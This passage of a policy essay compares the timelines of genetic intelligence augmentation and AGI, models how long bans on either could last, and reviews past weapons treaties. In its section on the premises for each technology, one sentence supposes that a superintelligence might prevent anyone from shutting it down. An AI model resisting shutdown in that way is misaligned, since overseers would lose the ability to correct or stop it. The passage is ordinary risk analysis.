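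Public opinion is a bigger obstacle for weak methods, which need many more users. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13, 19 and 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that attitudes to IVF were about as negative before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterward.

### What forecasters expect

The most specific forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events. These are its users' medians from 2025 and the first half of 2026:

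| Event | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 babies selected as embryos for intelligence | October 2028 | not given | 118 |
| First birth from human IVG | March 2032 | 2028 to 2038 | 46 |
| First baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm | December 2033 | 2029 to 2039 | 72 |
| First baby selected using at least 50 eggs collected at once | October 2034 | 2028 to 2043 | 38 |
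| Some country selects embryos for intelligence on a large scale | December 2049 | 2038 to 2068 | 37 |

The first date comes from Metaculus' *When will 100 babies be born whose embryos were selected* (2020). The next three come from emilowk's question *When will we see the first live birth* (2021) and Metaculus' *When will the first human baby from stem cell-derived gametes be born?* (2019). The last comes from Metaculus' *When will some country do widespread embryo selection for intelligence?*, where forecasters also gave an 11 percent chance that no country will do so this century.

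Children selected in 2049 would start their careers between 2070 and 2075. Applying the same delay to the middle half of the forecast gives a range from about 2060 to 2090. But large-scale selection could still be weak, so this isn't a forecast for strong augmentation.

In Metaculus' *By 2050, will genetic engineering techniques be available which can raise IQ* (2022), 242 forecasters gave a 58 percent chance of techniques that add 10 IQ points. Beck, who wrote an essay on the question for the site, thinks embryo selection is by far the most likely way to achieve this. With the best commercial score, a 10-point gain would take about 35 embryos, more than most couples can produce without IVG. That gain would still be far short of strong augmentation, which Benson-Tilsen defined in 2026 as a gain of more than 37 points. In 2024, his goal was for many people to be about 105 points above the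 mean.

Researchers' estimates are about as early as the Metaculus dates for IVG. PET's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab* reports that in 2025 Katsuhiko Hayashi, who made the first mouse eggs from skin cells, thought his team was about seven years from viable lab-grown human sperm. Madhyamam's *Scientists say lab grown sperm and eggs just a few years away* reports that Rod Mitchell, a fertility specialist in Edinburgh, thought growing sperm or eggs from immature reproductive cells might take as little as five years. Starting with those cells is easier because they have already begun to become sperm or eggs.

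Others are more cautious. 文 quotes Eoin Whelan, one of the Pennsylvania researchers who grew early human sperm cells in mice, as saying in July 2026 that clinical use was still a long way off. The team next hopes to test whether such cells work in macaques, because the same experiment in people would raise ethical problems. Progress from mice to humans has also been slow. According to Conception, ten years passed between Hayashi's usable mouse eggs and the first early human eggs.

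The Metaculus median for IVG falls in 2032, exactly seven years after Hayashi gave his estimate. Forecasters may have adopted his figure, and if so, the two dates are not independent evidence. Metaculus users also gave dates 21 months apart for two nearly identical events, the first IVG birth and the first baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, is even less reliable. Other markets next to Manifold's *When will we see the first viable human case*, which had five traders, put the chance of an IVG baby at 50 percent before 2030 and 55 percent before 2040, leaving only 5 percent for the whole of the 2030s. The three traders in Manifold's *In which year will the first baby be born* gave an 85 percent chance of a legal gene-edited baby before 2036, which looks too high because Dieter Egli's team concluded in September 2026 that base editing of human embryos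 was not yet safe for clinical use. The eight traders in Manifold's *When will some country do widespread embryo selection for intelligence?* spread their bets from 2025 to 2100 and gave no five-year period more than 15 percent.

Benson-Tilsen, who has probably thought about augmentation more than any of these forecasters, summarized his 2024 overview of methods in what he fairly called a "table of made-up numbers". AGI forecasters can draw on surveys of thousands of researchers and years of measurements of what AI can do, but augmentation has no comparable survey of biologists and no measured trend to extend.

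### The chance that AGI comes first

A rough test is how likely it is that AGI won't have arrived by the time the augmented children grow up. That depends on the yearly chance of AGI arriving. If that chance is a constant 1.7 percent, the median arrival date is 2066, as in the claim. At 5 percent the median is around 2040, and at 10 percent it is in the early 2030s.

| Augmented people start work | 1.7% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
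|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 66% | 29% | 8% |
| 2065 | 51% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 2075 | 43% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2090 | 33% | 4% | 0.1% |

Someone who dates both technologies to the mid-2060s should therefore think that either could come first. The spring 2026 expert panel's forecasts implied a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2065 or never, while forecasts based on trends imply more like 10 or 15 percent. These are upper limits on the chance that augmentation expected in 2065 comes first, because it may arrive late or never. If it has only a 50 percent chance of arriving at all, these limits fall by half.

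This is the basis of the usual objection to genetic augmentation as a defence against AGI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* argues that a child born today won't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, which is too late to help if AGI arrives within 15. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* likewise thinks augmentation will "very clearly" be much slower than superintelligence. The reply is that there is a substantial chance of having enough time, and that brain implants or signalling molecules might in theory be much faster.

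### Year 40 instead of year 50

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic augmentation is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But he argues that speeding it up is still worthwhile, because nobody can be sure that AGI will come so soon. Suppose augmented people would eventually make the world safe from AGI, and that extra work now would let them do it in year 40 instead of year 50. The extra work saves the world only if AGI would have arrived between those years. With a constant yearly chance, the probability of that is the chance of no AGI by year 40 minus the chance of no AGI by year 50:

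- At 5 percent a year: 0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points.
- At 10 percent a year: 0.90^40 − 0.90^50 = 0.015 − 0.005, or about 1 percentage point.

If the chance of AGI arriving is 1.7 percent a year, the rate that fits the claim, the gain is about 8 points. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether augmentation or AGI would come first. At 5 percent a year, AGI still has an 87 percent chance of arriving before year 40. Benson-Tilsen argues that a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a lot, especially when so few people are working on it.

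His fuller model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), gives somewhat smaller gains. It assumes that augmented people achieve nothing for 20 years after the method exists, then need to complete ten stages of research that average two years each. At a 5 percent yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, and having it in 5 years instead of 10 lowers it by 2.3. Even if the method is available in 5 years, the research has only about a 10 percent chance of being finished before AGI arrives in this model.

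Dropping the assumption of a constant yearly chance of AGI, which looks like the weakest assumption, can make Benson-Tilsen's case stronger. Suppose a forecaster sees a 75 percent chance that current methods are nearly good enough, so that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, and a 25 percent chance that some barrier cuts the yearly chance to 2 percent. This forecaster's median for AGI is less than five years away. Yet reaching safety in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of getting there before AGI by about 2 percentage points, twice as much as at a constant 10 percent a year, and almost all of that gain comes from the case with the barrier. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists dropping the error bars from a forecast as a common mistake. Treating a median of 15 years as a deadline, as in the objection about children being too young, is an example of that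 mistake.

The other assumptions all make the gain look larger than it is. The calculation assumes that AGI would otherwise be fatal, that augmented people would remove the danger, and that money and effort now could save ten years. Benson-Tilsen says the results should be scaled down for the first two. If each of the three has a 50 percent chance of being true, the gain at 5 percent a year falls from 5.2 points to about 0.6.

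### How each technology could change the other's date

The calculation also wrongly treats the two dates as independent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers. Suppose ten years of biological research remain in 2030, and AI makes it go ten times as fast from then on. The method would be ready in 2031 instead of 2040, and the children would start work in 2056 instead of 2065. A hundredfold speedup would save less than one more year, because AI can't speed up childhood. It also can't quickly show whether a child will stay healthy for life.

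AI that could speed up biology this much would be AGI or close to it, so it would bring augmentation forward mostly in cases where AGI was already going to come first. Methods that work on adults could benefit much more, because they don't require waiting for children to grow up.

In the other direction, smarter people might build AGI sooner. Bostrom argued in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that enhanced people would make faster progress in computer science and so "hasten the day when machines overtake us". He still thought enhancement was probably worth it, because more competent people would manage the transition better. But that depends on whether enhancement helps safety research or AI development more. AI developers can quickly see whether a new system performs better, while safety researchers have no equally clear test of whether a system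 would stay safe once it was much more intelligent. A modest rise in ability could therefore help developers first.

Suppose, in the year-40 example, that augmented people start work 15 years before they make AGI safe, and that their presence raises the yearly chance of AGI from 5 to 8 percent during that time. The gain from reaching safety in year 40 instead of year 50 then falls from 5.2 to 3.2 percentage points. It stays positive because the example assumes that nobody else could make AGI safe. If ordinary researchers would have done so by year 45 anyway, the chance of reaching safety before AGI arrives is 9.9 percent without augmentation and 7.9 percent with it, so augmentation would do net harm.

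Augmentation might also delay AGI. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a credible plan for making people more capable would weaken the argument that the world needs AGI to become prosperous, though he doubts the effect would be large. Companies expect AI to be cheaper than people and available much sooner, so they would have little reason to wait. He is more hopeful that augmented people could improve society's decisions about AGI, or find ways to maintain a strict ban.

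But unaugmented people would have to start that ban, since augmented adults are decades away. Benson-Tilsen points out that if augmentation is the only long-term solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause on AGI last a year longer. If a ban began in 2027 and the first augmented adults took it over in 2065, people of ordinary ability would have to maintain it for 38 years.

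## The argument that both technologies will eventually be built

Thirty-eight years is a long time for a ban to last, and many people think that no ban on such a valuable technology could last for ever. Their argument has four premises:

1. **Possibility.** The laws of physics allow the technology.
2. **Demand.** Enough companies, governments or individuals want it.
3. **Accumulation.** Knowledge builds up, so the technology keeps getting easier and cheaper to develop.
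4. **Asymmetry.** A ban has to succeed every year, but developers have to succeed only once.

If all four are true, it seems to follow that someone will eventually build both AGI and strong augmentation. This is a good reason to expect a weak ban to fail, but it doesn't show that every ban must fail.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The best-known general version of this argument is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

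He compared research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The way the sand is poured determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills up if the pouring continues. A capability that nobody prioritised might come from work on something else, or general progress might make it so easy to develop that even a tiny effort would succeed.

Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever achieves it. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research continues. The conjecture wouldn't apply if research ended, as it would if humanity went extinct.

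Bostrom's conjecture applies as long as the "general techno-scientific enterprise" continues, which it would under a ban on one field. A world without AGI research would still have physics, medicine and most of computer science. The conjecture therefore implies that a ban on AGI or augmentation will eventually fail. But Bostrom allowed for exceptions in which people never develop a technology they could have developed, and a permanent ban would be one of them. Anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that a ban must fail assumes there are no such exceptions.

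His reasons for the conjecture also apply better to neglected technologies than to banned ones. In his analogy, sand fills a neglected corner of the box because nothing holds it back. Under a ban, governments would try to stop whoever makes the tiny effort. Still, general progress would make a ban harder to enforce, because smaller projects could succeed and those are harder to detect.

Even if the conjecture is true, Bostrom's distinction between having a capability and using it still matters, more so for augmentation than for AGI. Scientists could know how to add 40 IQ points to a child without any clinic ever doing it. Developing AGI is much more likely to lead to its use, because a finished system could be stolen or copied, or could act on its own.

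The conjecture also has no time limit. In a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom asked people who doubt that such technologies will ever arrive whether they mean never, or only not in the next fifty, two hundred or ten thousand years. The same question applies to people who think the technologies are inevitable. The technologies could be certain to arrive within ten thousand years but not within the next hundred, which matter far more to a government deciding whether to ban something. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, criticises the habit of treating temporary delays as no delay at all.

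### The chance that a ban survives

If a ban's annual failure probability, *p*, stays constant, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2 percent, the ban has a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 46 percent chance of lasting the 38 years from 2027 to 2065. If *p* is 0.5 percent, those chances rise to 78 and 83 percent. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years, a ban would need an annual failure probability of about 0.2 percent.

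If the yearly risk of failure, *p*, stays constant, the ban's chance of survival falls towards zero over time, however small *p* is. If the risk varies from year to year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_T). As long as failure is never certain in any one year, this product tends to zero only if the yearly risks add up without limit. If their sum is finite, the ban has some chance of lasting for ever.

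| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 36% | 13% | 0% |
| Stays at 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0% |
| Starts at 0.5% and doubles every 20 years | 51% | 1% | 0% |
| Starts at about 2% and falls slowly (1/51, 1/52, 1/53…) | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every 10 years | 76% | 75% | 75% |

A ban can be certain to fail eventually even if its risk of failing falls every year. If the risk is 1/51 in the first year, 1/52 in the second and so on, the ban's chance of lasting *T* years is 50/(50 + *T*). That chance drops to 10 percent after 450 years and keeps falling toward zero, because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

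If a ban's yearly risk of failing starts at 2 percent and falls gradually, halving every decade, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.29. When each yearly risk is small, the ban's chance of surviving is roughly *e* to the power of minus their sum, so about 75 percent of such bans (*e*^−0.29) would last forever. Most of the failures would happen in the first 20 years. If the risk instead stayed at 2 percent for a full decade before each halving, the sum would be 0.4 and about 67 percent would last.

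Bostrom made the same mathematical point about a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. He wrote that the cycle is certain to end eventually unless the chance of ending it falls to zero fast enough. He thought a society that stayed at one level of technology might last longer, for example under a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance.

Whether the risk rises or falls therefore matters more in the long run than where it starts. Accumulating knowledge pushes it up, because a violator needs less money and skill each year. But specialists also retire without training successors, investors put their money elsewhere, and people get used to living without the technology, all of which push it down. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger for AGI or augmentation, so the assumption that the risk would halve every decade is only an illustration.

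Uncertainty about *p* also makes a ban more likely to last a long time than the average value of *p* suggests. Suppose a ban's annual probability of failure is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3.9 percent, which averages to 2 percent. The ban then has a 54 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 41 percent chance of lasting 200. If its annual probability of failure were known to be 2 percent, those chances would be 36 percent and less than 2 percent. Almost all of the 41 percent comes from the possibility that the annual probability is 0.1 percent.

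### Whether technology follows a fixed path

People who think a technology is inevitable often believe that inventions come in a fixed order. The economist Heilbroner (1967) made the classic case for this view in *Do Machines Make History?*, pointing out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely advances in leaps, and that experts can often predict its general direction decades ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700.

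Heilbroner explained this order by arguing that a society can build only what it knows about and has the workshops to make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder, even though Hero of Alexandria had described a simple steam engine long before.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, takes this idea much further. *The future of AI is already written*, by its founders, argues that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it. It says that new technologies usually appear soon after they become possible, and that isolated societies facing similar problems develop the same basic technologies.

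Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is essential. If Charles Hall hadn't found a cheap way to smelt aluminium in 1886, Paul Héroult would still have found it that year. But no government was trying to stop either of them, so we can't learn much from the example about whether a law that applied to everyone could have worked. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out anything that was never invented, including anything a ban might have prevented.

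Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, a society may not take the next step. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop and apply the technology, and he called his evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. He also stressed that invention is a social activity that only some societies pursue.

Later historians went further in this direction. They studied how particular inventions developed, such as the modern bicycle, and found people with competing ideas making choices, with nothing inevitable about the result. Allan Dafoe wrote his thesis on this debate and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that scholars who look closely at individual decisions usually find choice, while those who look at centuries of history usually find patterns that nobody controls. He thinks both can be right, because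 individual choices can shape small changes while larger forces drive the long-term trend.

Dafoe thinks military and economic competition produces the long-term patterns. A society can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival uses the technology to become richer or stronger, it has to adopt the technology too or risk losing its resources to the rival. His example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. As he tells it, the government gathered everyone who could make firearms and paid them not to, until the country lost the skill. This lasted roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated their cannon, and Japan went through about 15 years of revolution before it set out to modernise.

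This example supports inevitability less than it seems to. Japan held out for two centuries, long enough to count as a durable ban, and its isolation ended because of pressure from countries that had never agreed to it. A global ban would have no such outsiders. Bostrom argued that a country that stopped its own growth in the past would eventually face stronger rivals that could invade it or force it to reform, but a world with a single highest authority would have no outside competitor.

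Competition would still threaten a global ban from within, because any member could get ahead by cheating. Members would have to detect cheating before it gave the cheater an advantage, a problem the shoguns didn't face with foreign navies. Dafoe's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban by one country or a small group than against one that covers every country able to build the technology.

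### Technologies that people have left alone

A more direct objection is that people often don't develop valuable technologies even when they could. Grace, who also led the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, lists many that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed or stopped, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

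She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

One of the clearest cases is cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could gain tens of billions of dollars a year on its own. Countries don't do it because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has held back that research.

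The survival formula shows roughly how much such a case proves. AI Impacts dates the restraint from either 1974 or 2006. If it began in 1974, it has lasted 52 years. Restraint with a 5 percent yearly risk of failure would last that long only 7 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent at a 0.5 percent risk. If it began in 2006, the figures are 36 and 90 percent. The evidence therefore favours the lower risk by about 11 to 1 if the restraint began in 1974, but only by 2.5 to 1 if it began in 2006. Both ratios overstate the evidence for the lower risk, because researchers looking for examples of restraint naturally choose cases where it lasted.

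There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas adds that after a project is abandoned, people often assume it could never have worked.

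Some of his other examples are weaker. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered at least as much. Electric cars also came back once batteries improved, as the completion conjecture predicts.

Human genetic modification may be the most relevant of these cases. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies. But nobody yet has a safe way to raise a child's intelligence by editing, so governments have given up little by holding back. Their restraint would be much better evidence if it continued after such a method worked.

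### How belief in inevitability can cause a race

The demand for a dangerous technology also depends on what people think their rivals will do. Grace compares an ordinary arms race with one in which building the weapon might destroy everyone. In her simplified game, building AI costs one unit. If either side builds it, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive and only one side has built it, that side takes ten units from the other. Each side can expect these payoffs:

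| | The other side builds | The other side doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each side's best choice is to do whatever the other does, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. If one side thinks the other will build with probability *q*, it can expect −1 − 5*q* from building and −10*q* from holding back, so building is better when *q* is above 20 percent. In this game, if each side sees a one in four chance that the other will build, both should build. Each can then expect to lose six units, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

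A belief that AGI is inevitable can therefore help to make it so. Each developer concludes that someone will build it and only the winner is undecided, which makes racing seem harmless. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A Cosmos Institute blog post replying to Mechanize adds that belief in inevitability gives people an excuse for speeding up harmful technologies. Countries that had signed a ban would also have a reason to prepare in secret if they expected it to collapse, and this would make the ban more likely to fail in any given year.

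The game's outcome depends heavily on its payoffs, which Grace made up. With her numbers, each side should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. She reports that the median AI researcher puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which makes the game an ordinary arms race. But she notes that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If the loss is 100 times the cost of the research instead of ten, each side should always build only if that chance is below about 8 percent. On that assumption, many researchers' estimates are high enough for mutual restraint to be stable.

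In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes a political version of this argument. He says that companies are racing for a share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output, and that governments fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. But he calls the supposed inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" in the last chapter, *The choice before us*, and thinks governments could still agree to strict limits.

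That is a fair description of humanity as a whole, but not of any one company. A company that stops on its own doesn't prevent AGI if its competitors continue. Dafoe makes a similar point in response to the complaint that talk of inevitability deprives people of agency. He says people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of what they can change, or they will waste effort where competition cancels it out. Aguirre and Dafoe disagree less than their language suggests, since Aguirre also wants governments to change the conditions that make companies race.

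The belief that AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling and still be true. Persuading people otherwise would remove one reason to race to build it, but money and military advantage would still be reasons.

### How well the premises fit each technology

There is better evidence that strong augmentation is physically possible than that AGI is. Brilliant people already exist, so biology clearly allows a world with many more of them. The human brain also shows that matter can produce general intelligence, but not that computers can match it at an affordable cost. Still, developers are much closer to building AGI than to achieving strong augmentation.

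Demand is much stronger for AGI than for augmentation. Companies can sell each AI improvement within months, whereas an investment in augmented children takes decades to pay off. Maas finds that restraint was helped in the past when the path to a technology was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the technology, and when the public was averse to it. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI. Augmentation has a long path and faces more public aversion, but companies can sell fertility treatment and disease prevention in the meantime.

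Without a ban, the accumulation of knowledge also helps AGI more than augmentation. Dafoe notes that the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computers were powerful enough to use them. Once computing became cheap enough for any PhD student to experiment, someone was very likely to find the breakthroughs. But a ban could reverse this. Governments could restrict the advanced chips and large computing projects that AGI research depends on, if they accepted the economic cost. They would find it much harder to stop research into infertility and inherited disease, which would keep making augmentation easier.

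One successful project might be enough to defeat a ban on AGI, because its developers could run many copies of the system, and a superintelligence might prevent anyone from shutting it down. A single augmented child wouldn't have a comparable effect. Strong augmentation requires many people and takes decades, so governments would have time to find an illegal programme and close it.

If each ban has a 2 percent chance of being seriously violated each year, and any serious violation ends the AGI ban, the AGI ban has a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If governments can contain three out of four serious violations of the augmentation ban, that ban has only a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year and a 78 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Any augmented children born before a violation was contained would still grow up, but a few dozen exceptionally able people would fall far short of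 strong augmentation.

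## What past bans on technologies achieved

Treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have helped keep most countries from having them, but governments have violated all three kinds of treaty. Bans have held best when violators needed rare materials and had little to gain. If a single hidden success could defeat a ban on AGI, the ban would have to stop every attempt, and no past ban has come close to doing that.

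| Restriction | Who wanted the technology | How visible a violation was | Who enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from 1970 | Governments with armed rivals | Fairly visible | Inspectors, the UN Security Council and the great powers | Four more countries built them |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | A few governments | Hardly visible | Nobody with power to inspect | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
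| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | A few governments | Large stocks visible, small ones not | Inspectors and the UN Security Council | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria used gas |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from 1974 | Scientists, later companies | Visible once published | Other scientists, then funders | Relaxed within about five years |
| Unlicensed gunmaking in Japan, from the early 1600s | Lords and villagers | Visible, as gunsmiths were few | The shogun's government | Controls lasted about 250 years, but guns stayed common |

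### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while all other members promise not to acquire any. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members comply. The agency can only report a violation (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The UN Security Council decides whether to respond with sanctions or force.

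Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, up from four at the time, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 China and Israel had built weapons and India had tested a device, bringing the total to seven. There are nine today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook.

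The comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing what might happen if nuclear test ban talks failed, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban that summer. He had also overestimated the danger before. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. The actual number was five, even though the NPT did not exist yet. Later forecasters also overestimated how many countries would build a bomb. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and incentives to do so, according to the history site Bunk, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built one.

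Most countries that considered nuclear weapons never got them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a weapons programme and 10 that acquired weapons. Most countries that launched a programme succeeded, and most of those that never got weapons had decided not to launch one. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

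It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most willing to promise not to build them. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, matched members with non-members that looked similar, including in their likelihood of joining. It estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

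The nearly sixfold difference is more useful than either figure, because a 1.14 percent annual chance for each of about 190 members would mean about two new programmes a year, far more than the world has seen. The study also had no measure of how much each government secretly wanted the bomb. But an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result, so the treaty probably helped.

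Secret nuclear weapons programmes have usually failed. *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not* (Dizikes, 2022) describes research by the political scientist Vipin Narang, who calls countries that work in secret "hiders". Other countries caught Libya, Iraq and Syria before they had a weapon, though Narang says Syria was within weeks of finishing its reactor when Israel bombed the site in 2007. South Africa is the only hider that succeeded. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea each relied instead on a powerful ally that tolerated or supported their work. The great powers could have put more pressure on all three but had other priorities.

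Inspectors have missed secret nuclear programmes. Iraq hid a large one from the IAEA while it was a member of the NPT, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. Still, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea, the only member to leave, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

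Whether this record is good enough depends on what counts as failure. Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons in the 56 years since the NPT took effect, or one every 14 years. If a single new nuclear power ended the ban, the ban would have about a 7 percent chance of failing each year and a 2.5 percent chance of lasting 50 years. India, Pakistan and South Africa weren't members when they built their weapons. Counting only North Korea gives a 1.8 percent chance of failing each year and a 41 percent chance of lasting 50 years. The world could survive four more nuclear powers, so people reasonably call the NPT a success, but a ban on AGI with the same record might fail completely.

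The treaty is also under strain. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran at first kept to the deal after the United States abandoned it in 2018, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew. The United States and Israel have since attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. A country has less reason to accept inspections if other countries may bomb the inspected sites anyway. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a dispute over Iran was an important reason the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document in May, their third failure in a row. By November, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from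 NPT* (2026).

An unrelated dispute can also end an agreement. New START limited how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could deploy, and each side inspected the other's. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

### Biological weapons

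The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody has the power to inspect member countries. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon began secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, largely using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

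Other countries had clues about the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to visit the laboratory. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

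The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it had little military need for biological weapons. It cheated partly out of mistrust. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

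Members have since tried to add inspections, but Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposal because it might have revealed companies' secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this kind of problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying without seeing so much that they put its security at risk. That is especially hard in biology, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons.

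### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans the production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members' facilities and checks that they destroy their stocks. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects in another country, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

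The United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons in 2023, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention now has declared stocks. Few other treaties have eliminated so many weapons. But gas had limited military value against troops with masks and protective clothing, and the countries with the largest stocks also had nuclear weapons. Those countries gave up much less than they would have by abandoning their nuclear weapons.

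Syria was the most serious violator of the convention. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some of its capability, and its forces later used both sarin and chlorine. In 2021, members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The penalty was mild partly because Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

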